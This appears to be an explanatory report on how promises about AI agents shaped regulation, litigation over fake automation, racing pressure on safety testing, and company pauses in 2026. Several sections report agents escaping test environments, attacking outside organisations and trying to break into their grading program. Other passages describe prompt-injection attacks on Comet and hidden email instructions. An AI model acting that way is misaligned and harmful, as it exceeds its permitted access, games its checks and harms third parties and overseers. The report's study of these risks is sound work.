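| EU transparency rules | August 2026 | Tell people when they are dealing with AI | Yes |
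| EU high-risk rules | December 2027 for most listed uses | Manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight | Yes |

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), legislators deliberately regulated AI systems in general so that they wouldn't have to update the law for each new design. They settled the text in June 2024, before the best-known promises about agents, so the EU has a binding law that covers agents but wasn't based on those promises.

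General rules can be hard to apply to agents. In early 2026 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, still had no guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply with the EU AI Act if its behaviour drifts over time in ways its provider can't trace. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a nonprofit, expected the Act's technical standards to miss some of the risks from agents.

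### How sales talk can bring legal duties

Under the AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by the provider's "promotional or sales materials, and statements" as well as its technical documents, so a promise can change a company's legal duties.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a provider that presents its system as useful for almost everything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be treated as intending those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising contradicts the exclusion. If a company's terms forbid customers to use its agent for hiring, but its launch video shows the agent ranking job applications, the Commission would consider the agent high-risk. Dividing the work among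 several agents wouldn't change this, because the draft treats linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

The opposite holds in US securities law, where a vague promise is safer than a precise one. A company that sells "a digital worker for any office job" in Europe could take on every duty that applies to recruitment software, while a rival that sells an agent for matching invoices would avoid them. If the European approach survives, it should encourage narrower promises.

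This part of the guidelines may not survive, because they are still a draft. Even when final, they won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. It's also unclear whether a chief executive's blog post about the future of work counts as a statement about a particular product. And until the high-risk rules apply, a company faces no consequences under them for a grand slogan.

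### What Presto claimed

US authorities have pursued companies over false claims about automation. The best-documented case concerns Presto Automation, a Californian company whose main AI product, Presto Voice, took orders at drive-through restaurants. The facts below come from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), whose findings Presto neither admitted nor denied.

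In November 2021 Presto agreed to go public by merging with a listed shell company. It told investors about "Presto's automated voice ordering technology", but until September 2022 every unit in commercial use ran on another company's technology. Presto's own version then turned customers' speech into text and showed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who typed in every order. Between October 2022 and May 2023 Presto filed five registration statements claiming that the product eliminated human order taking.

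Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders went through without "intervention", but it counted only intervention by the restaurant's own staff. People overseas could have typed in every order without lowering that figure. In January 2023 one executive objected that Presto was quoting its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Investors put about $55.5 million into Presto around the time of its merger and another $9.5 million in May 2023. Presto corrected its claims late that year, after learning that the SEC was investigating. Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares in August 2024 and then delisted them. In January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto not to break the same rules again. The settlement involved no payment, Perera (2025) reported in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*. A week before the order, Presto (2025) had announced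 the sale of its assets to a group of investors who planned to expand the voice business.

The SEC's order came more than three years after the first misleading statements. By then the product had improved. From June 2023 Presto tested a version in which people entered about 70% of orders and software handled the rest. Agents are improving much faster than that, so an exaggerated claim about one could come true before a regulator acts on it, though the claim would still have misled the people who paid for the agent at the time.

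### The present is easier to police than the future

Nate, a shopping start-up, promised an app that would buy goods from any online shop after a single tap, with AI filling in the sizes, addresses and payment details. Kevin Weil later predicted something similar for ChatGPT. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Nate's former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made purchases by hand, and that he raised more than $40 million partly by hiding this.

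Matthew Podolsky, then the acting US attorney in Manhattan, argued in the announcement *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that such deception takes money from legitimate start-ups and makes investors doubt real breakthroughs. He was defending the investors who had lost money and also the credibility of AI promises in general.

The Presto and Nate cases both concern what a product could already do. An investigator can check a claimed automation rate against the company's records, but can't do the same for a prediction about what agents will do in 2028. Agent washing, such as calling an old script an agent, is also a claim about a current product, but it's hard to prove false because "agent" has no agreed definition.

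The case against Air AI, which sold conversational AI and related business opportunities to entrepreneurs, comes closer to being about a promise. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused the company of falsely telling buyers that they were likely to earn substantial sums, and of misrepresenting its refunds and the performance of what it sold. Although an earnings forecast is about the future, a seller should have evidence for it when making it, and the FTC can ask to see that evidence.

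Air AI and its owners settled in 2026 and accepted a ban on marketing business opportunities. CFO Dive reports that the settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but that the defendants will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. The ban will probably deter others more than the payment will.

These cases make it riskier to lie about current products, but they don't restrict most claims about future ones. A cautious lawyer might even advise a company to phrase its boldest claims as predictions.

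### Growth as a reason for fewer rules

Officials who want lighter regulation often cite the benefits they expect from AI. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued in the order that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that American AI companies needed to be free of cumbersome rules to win.

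These arguments are about AI in general. Promises of a digital workforce may have made the potential gains from AI look larger, but that is an inference. NIST's February announcement is more direct evidence, because it mentions agents' productivity, the risk of slow adoption and American dominance together. But NIST was arguing for voluntary standards, not against any state's law.

A belief in rapid progress can support different policies. If agents will soon do much of the world's office work, a legislator can reasonably conclude that bad rules would be very expensive, or that the country needs good ones quickly. Dario Amodei, who has made some of the boldest predictions about AI, publicly opposed the ten-year ban because he thought the technology was moving too fast for it.

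On 29 June 2026, EU ministers gave final approval to delaying part of the AI Act. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. In the Council of the EU's press release on the decision, *Artificial Intelligence*, Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, said it would help create the conditions "for innovation and growth to thrive". PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes a European Parliament negotiator who wanted Europe to become "an AI continent". Neither mentioned agents in these remarks, so here too the link to promises about agents is only an inference.

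Another reason for the delay, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, is that it gives officials more time to write the standards and guidelines that companies need in order to comply. Most of the main standards were still confidential working drafts in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, and the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year, months after the original deadline. That could explain a delay even without promises about growth. The same law also bans AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent, so legislators were adding rules as well as removing them.

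Still, the delay gives providers of agents that screen job applicants 16 more months without the high-risk duties. If agents' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimates for software tasks, they would grow about 22-fold in that time.

### The 2026 inquiries

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

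The EU's response became public on 14 October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

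On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. Publicly, a Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The Commission may lack the power it needs, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act would cover agents on sale but could miss the most capable ones while they are still in the laboratory.

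The European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide sales in the previous financial year. On Anthropic's 2025 revenue of about $4.6 billion, the maximum would be about $138 million. The maximum for a fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 sales, and 3% of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of that year alone is about $1 billion.

The FTC has made its own demands of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Its main legal power covers unfair and deceptive practices, so in principle it could examine a careless test or a misleading promise.

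### Did attention follow promises or incidents?

The dates help to answer this, though not completely.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act, with no separate category for agents |
| September 2024 to March 2025 | Benioff, Altman, Huang and Amodei make their best-known promises |
| January 2026 | CAISI asks for information on agent security, and Singapore launches its framework |
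| February 2026 | NIST starts its agent initiative |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| August 2026 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| October 2026 | The EU's requests for information become public, and US agencies publish incident practices |
| December 2026 | Bloomberg reports the plan for formal EU investigations |

The guidance came about six months before OpenAI's disclosure, so the summer's incidents can't have prompted it. Industry promises may have, since they had been circulating for more than a year. But agents had also improved. When NIST announced its initiative, it noted that they could already work for hours and write and debug code. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) presents CAISI's January request as a response to agents' growing use and their security risks. The rapid growth of coding agents at the end of 2025 would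 have given officials good reason to act when they did, even without the promises.

The EU inquiries were a response to incidents. The AI Office asked about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in Europe, questions that no promise about a digital workforce would have prompted. The timing of the inquiries is weaker evidence than it looks, because the office couldn't have used its enforcement powers before August, however worried it was.

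Incidents also seem to lead regulators to act more firmly. Before July, governments mostly offered voluntary guidance on agents. Afterwards, the Commission started using binding powers against named companies.

### Foresight or distraction?

CAISI was asking about the security of agents half a year before OpenAI's disclosure, which supports the view that regulators showed foresight. Replies were due by 9 March, so officials had four months to read them before the disclosure. The US agencies published their practices for handling incidents about three months after it, which is quick for three agencies working together. If they had begun only in July, they would have had to learn the subject while advising on it.

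Officials were less successful at predicting where incidents would start. Singapore wrote its framework for organisations that deploy agents, such as banks and retailers, but the summer's incidents began in the developers' own tests. A business that followed every recommendation could not have prevented those incidents, though it might have limited the damage from its own agents.

The opposing case is that agents drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made a broader version of this argument in March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They thought talk of hypothetical future systems distracted from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media, and that regulators should concentrate on what companies were doing now. An agency has a limited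 number of engineers and lawyers, and while they work on protocols for agents they can't check recruitment software for discrimination.

This is plausible, but showing that it happened would take evidence that agencies moved staff or money from older problems to agents, and the dates aren't enough. The EU postponed its protections for job applicants and borrowers in the same half-year that Singapore and the United States published guidance on agents, but those are different governments, and the unfinished standards would have caused trouble anyway. Regulators also kept working on present harms. The EU banned those nude-image systems, and the FTC settled with Air AI.

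How much officials have to give up to focus on agents depends on the kind of rule. Enforcing the EU's rules on recruitment software protects applicants from both agents and older programs. Standards for agent identity are useful only if people use agents, and they don't help someone who was wrongly refused a loan because of a ten-year-old scoring program.

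## Whether agents are released faster than they are made safe

The law still leaves most decisions about when an agent is safe enough to release to the company that sells it. Critics suspect that promises distort those decisions, roughly like this:

1. An executive promises an agent by a certain date, or investors come to expect a certain revenue from it.
2. Rivals hurry their own agents along so as not to lose customers, staff or funding.
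3. Nobody wants to move the release date, so the time for testing shrinks.
4. The agent goes on sale with gaps in its safeguards, and the company fills them after something has gone wrong.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how competition can weaken safety. If one company tests less so that it can release sooner, others feel pressure to do the same. They all end up investing less in safety than they would like, while their positions in the race stay much the same.

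Evidence that safety work has lagged doesn't show, by itself, that promises are to blame. Companies that made no promises would still hurry if being first gave them an advantage. Safety work could also fall behind without any hurry, because an agent that can run code for a whole day can do more kinds of damage than a chatbot. A month of tests that was enough for the chatbot may be far too little for the agent.

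### A model of a race

The standard model of such a race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

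and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two companies, with e and μ both equal to 1, that don't know how capable either of them is. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, which is worth 0.01 to it. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.005. Cutting pays, so both companies do it, and then do it again. The gain shrinks as they go, because winning is worth less when the winner's AI may fail. They stop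 at

s = μ / (en)

where n is the number of teams (if this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety). Here s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each company still wins half the time, just as it would have if neither had cut anything, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
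|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A small change in e or μ makes a very large difference. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains μ as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Nobody knows what e or μ would be for companies that sell agents, so the percentages can't be used as forecasts.

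The model also assumes a single race with a single winner. Real companies release a new agent every few months, and several can sell their agents at once. Customers will also pay more for an agent that doesn't delete their files, so some safety work helps a company compete. These differences should make real companies more careful than the model's teams. However, a disaster in the model ruins the team that caused it, while a company whose agent damages somebody else's computers may pay for only part of the harm, which would make it less careful.

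The model doesn't include promises, but it suggests how they could matter. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If a rival's announcement then convinces the leader that it is only 0.1 ahead, it will cut its safety level to 0.1, even though the rival hasn't improved. This is an extension of the model, because Armstrong and colleagues don't consider false information, but it is probably the clearest way for a promise alone to make agents less safe.

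Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people take risks when they think they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired volunteers to play a simplified AI race. In each round, a player could choose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

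Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns and found that players took more risks after an opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Patterns found this way often fail to reappear in new experiments. The players were also risking only their own winnings.

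### Which agents have published safety results

Researchers from MIT, Cambridge and other universities have twice reviewed the public documents on leading agents to see what their developers disclose. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 agents available at the end of 2024, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 a year later.

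| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | 67 | 30 |
| Agents with published results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 (7.5%) | 5 (17%) |
| Agents with documented safety testing by outsiders | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

The percentages rose slightly, but the two lists are too different to show a trend. The first included 18 academic projects and many specialised tools, while the second covered only widely used, general-purpose agents, mostly from large companies, which are likely to publish more.

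The indexes count what companies publish, so an agent with no published results may still have had months of private testing. Almost all the agents in the second index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which test those models. But Staufer and colleagues point out that tests of the model alone may miss dangerous behaviour that comes from an agent's tools, memory and planning. They found only four agents with safety documents about the agent itself.

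Developers had published capability test results for nine of the 30 agents and safety test results for five. The gap is smaller than the critics' argument would imply, and most developers published neither kind of result.

Companies that made bold promises about agents varied in how much they disclosed about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives made some of the best-known predictions, were among the most open, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of the index's safety categories. Salesforce, which promised a billion agents, offered customers optional safeguards but published little about any built-in ones. Large AI laboratories employ many safety researchers, while business-software companies employ few, which probably explains more of the difference than their executives' promises do.

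The agent that best fits the critics' account is Comet, a web browser made by Perplexity. Once a user gives Comet a task, it carries on without asking for approval, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it, by Perplexity or anyone else. In 2025, after its release, security researchers discovered that a malicious web page could insert instructions that Comet might follow as if they came from the user. It is hard to say whether Perplexity was responding to other companies' promises or wanted to be early in a new market.

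### Testing time at OpenAI

The most direct evidence that testing shrank is a *Financial Times* report from April 2025. According to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), OpenAI cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. One current tester called this reckless and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

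Comparing days of testing with the six months given to GPT-4 is somewhat unfair, because GPT-4 was a big advance on its predecessor, whereas by 2025 OpenAI was releasing new models every few months, each a smaller step. Automated tests can also do in an afternoon what used to take people weeks. However, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), for which the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, testing had also become less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing risks. Their accounts are good evidence that something had changed, even if some of the eight had a grievance.

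Both summaries link the change to competition, and City AM names Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as the rivals. Sam Altman had also suggested that agents might join the workforce in 2025, which gave him another reason to hurry, but that target was so vague that competition was probably a much stronger one.

### Safety frameworks with a clause about rivals

A company's safety framework is a promise about what the company will do before it trains or releases a more dangerous model. In 2023 Anthropic published the first well-known framework, in which it promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It made no exception for what competitors might be doing.

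The larger companies have since added such exceptions. In April 2025, four days after the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to stop even if its competitors did not. It argued that if a careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay a dangerous model only while it had a significant lead over its competitors. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which outsiders could examine.

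This rule closely resembles the racing model, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. A company can spend six months on precautions if it is six months ahead, and none if it is level with its rivals. Dario Amodei has since written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Competition was clearly the main cause here, because both companies named it as the reason. Promises about agents may have contributed by making the potential rewards look larger, and the pressure on Anthropic to pay for the computing power it has ordered may have contributed too. But both companies would have had reason to worry about being overtaken even without these factors.

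### The incidents of 2026

Over the summer, agents left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. At first, these incidents look like what the critics predicted. OpenAI's was the most serious. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, describes a large group of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also escaped from internal tests.

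The incidents happened while the companies were testing these agents, so shortened testing before release can't have caused them. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, explain that Anthropic's models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards so that evaluators could see what they were capable of. In one case, an outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Longer tests in an environment like that would only have given the agents more time to get out.

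The agents' capability seems to have mattered most. Someone who made the same mistake with a 2024 agent would probably never have noticed, because the agent couldn't have done much with an internet connection. By 2026, agents had become good at breaking into computers, but some testers were still using setups designed for weaker ones. Competition may explain why nobody had improved those setups sooner, but testers can misconfigure a test even without competition.

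The incidents therefore support a complaint about how agents are developed rather than how early they are released. Even a company that refuses to sell an agent until it is safe can put outsiders at risk while building it.

### Pauses and delayed releases

AI companies have also held agents back. Mills and Sabin report that OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to selected partners first, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before the public has access. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that in September 2026 OpenAI delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. By early November Anthropic was listing GPT-6 Astra's scores beside those of its own models, so the delay didn't last long.

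On 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection.

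The August pause is limited evidence that OpenAI does not put its deadlines above everything else. The company had said it would have an AI research intern by September 2026, and it stopped part of its training less than three weeks before it announced that it had one. However, the intern may already have been finished, in which case the pause would have threatened the deadline much less.

Anthropic stopped outside evaluators' cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own cyber tests, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to product work. Anthropic had earlier argued that it wouldn't need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules.

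These pauses show that companies can stop when they want to, even after promising a product. However, they lasted only days or weeks, and the companies started them after agents had already got out. The pauses are better evidence that incidents slow companies down than that companies were careful beforehand.

### The case for releasing weak agents early

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing AI gradually so that people can find faults while the systems are still weak. The argument is a good one. Suppose an agent sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a web page. If the company learns this when the agent has 10,000 users and can only fill in forms, the damage may be a few wrong bookings. If the company keeps the agent in a laboratory for three years, then releases it to 100 million people and gives it access to their bank accounts, the same fault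 could be catastrophic. Supporters have in mind discoveries like the faults that researchers found in Comet and other early browser agents.

Releasing weak agents early to learn about safety works only if they have the same faults as strong ones. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach much about the dangers of current ones, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Testing an agent that can't break out of its test environment won't reveal the environment's security holes. The company must also fix the faults it finds before it releases a stronger agent, and a race may not leave time for that. Rivals also learn from an early release how far the company has got, which generally makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

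Early release is a sensible way to find common faults that do limited harm, but it prepares developers poorly for a fault that appears only when an agent becomes capable enough for the fault to cause a disaster.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his first essay on slowing down, which called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and use the time to make them safe. He gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought that a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

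Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries, including China. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said the second needed the whole industry to take part and, in places, the government to help, because competitors that agree to slow down could face legal trouble.

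He went further in the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. Press reports differ on what he announced because he described more than one delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted this, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic had also held back the general release of some finished models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported this second delay.

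| Measure | What Anthropic undertook alone | What Amodei wants for every company |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Gave METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access | A legal duty to do the same |
| A wait before using a new model to improve the next one | 14 days, as an experiment | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Holding back training | At least six weeks for one model | Government power to block training or release when safeguards lag behind |
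| International limits | Nothing | Coordination with China on safety |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. Anthropic probably gives up more by moving these staff than by delaying the release, since it can't easily make up for the lost work of its best model builders.

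Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defended this position with some rough figures. If Anthropic's leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well when they build advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when a rival does, then by their own estimate stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The argument is coherent, but every company can make it about itself. If OpenAI's leaders believe the same figures with the companies swapped, neither company stops, and both believe they are acting responsibly.

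When Amodei, whose company sells AI agents, warns that they may soon be able to take over the internet, he is also making a claim about how powerful they will become. He acknowledges that people have accused him of hype for such statements. The warnings may make Claude sound impressive to some customers, but he has now attached costs to them, so advertising is a less convincing explanation.

### How other companies replied

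Within two days of the September essay, Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had responded differently in June, when Anthropic said that the world should have the option of a slowdown. OpenAI argued then that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That view is compatible with slowing down, but it also gives a company a respectable reason to wait for governments to act.

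On 29 September, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties, and the economist Li Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The heads of these companies have spoken warmly about going slower, but they haven't agreed on a speed.

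Some safety advocates criticised Anthropic. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters days later, on the day its shares began trading.

Amodei answers such critics by arguing that Anthropic can push the rest of the industry to adopt better practices, in what he calls a race to the top. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but says that Anthropic's example also draws others into the race for more powerful AI. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because he considers even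 Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

### How much a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, welcomed the November essay and then estimated how little its measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results from the group's model:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
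| 14-day wait for every new model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months later, and about 3.5–5 months later |

The first figure is surprisingly small because Anthropic delayed one stage of training but not its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks on experiments that improve the next model. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low, and he says all the figures for the long wait are highly uncertain. But it makes sense that a single late start causes less delay than a rule that applies to every model, because the delays from the rule add up.

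The group disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time the world needs. Amodei writes that good choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that reducing them that far would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate, then resume slowly if China refuses.

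Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how to slow AI development. CyberScoop reports that Amodei prefers to block powerful models until their safeguards catch up, because this rewards companies for making AI safer. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that goes into AI research. Amodei's approach gives companies the better incentive, but somebody has to decide when a safeguard is good enough, and Lifland argues that the science of assessing these risks can't yet settle such disputes. A limit on computing power is much easier for officials to check, because they can count chips.

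Gan estimates how much racing speeds companies up. He models three laboratories during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance. If they kept racing but all raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%.

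He gives two reasons for the hurry: laboratories compete for the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Competition for the prize explains about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders of removing the causes. That share falls to 44% if one assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. When a single laboratory slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit.

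Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, whose staff had chosen them by judgment. He then set the strength of competition in his model so that racing laboratories would choose the speed he had assumed. The model therefore can't show that competition makes companies go this fast. It does show that, if the danger is close to that large, spending more on safety at full speed would be a poor substitute for slowing down together.

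### What a delay costs the company

If the critics are right about the first step of the chain, investors are likely to punish a company that delays its next product. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the November essay, a gain of about $260 billion at the valuation implied by the share sale.

Investors may have decided that a careful company is less likely to suffer a disastrous incident or a harsh new law. They may also have noticed that Anthropic can keep selling its existing models during six weeks without pretraining. But Nolan notes that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and investors who believed them could have bought shares for that reason alone. Without an event study, nobody can say how much the delay affected the share price, only that it didn't obviously frighten people who had bought shares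 in the hope of very rapid growth.

How much a delay hurts a company depends more on what rivals do in the meantime. If METR's estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time holds, the length of software task that the best agents can do grows by about 30% in six weeks. A company that made no progress in that time would fall behind by that much, which customers would notice but many would tolerate. After six months, rivals' agents could do tasks more than three times as long as the company's own. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, so Anthropic would probably lose a lot of them if it stood still for that long. In the September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety work an extra year or two, but a company that slowed down alone for that long would have little business left.

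## What safety researchers work on

Amodei wants to give safety researchers an extra year or two, and many of them would use it to work on agents. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, safety staff at AI companies worried mostly about what a model might write, such as abuse, convincing lies or instructions for making a weapon. Text does no harm until somebody reads it, so a company could prevent much of it by training its model to refuse and by filtering its replies. An agent can also do harm directly, for example by sending money or deleting files.

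### From harmful text to harmful action

The most immediate new problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in text it reads. A language model receives its user's instructions and the emails or web pages it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts to follow. A thief can hide an instruction in an email, in white letters on a white background, and an agent that sorts the inbox may follow it. Training helps, but attackers can target many people at once. If agents ignore 99% of such emails and a thief sends one to 100,000 users, about 1,000 agents will follow the instruction. Developers therefore also try to limit the damage, for example by making an agent that reads strangers' emails get its user's approval before it sends anything.

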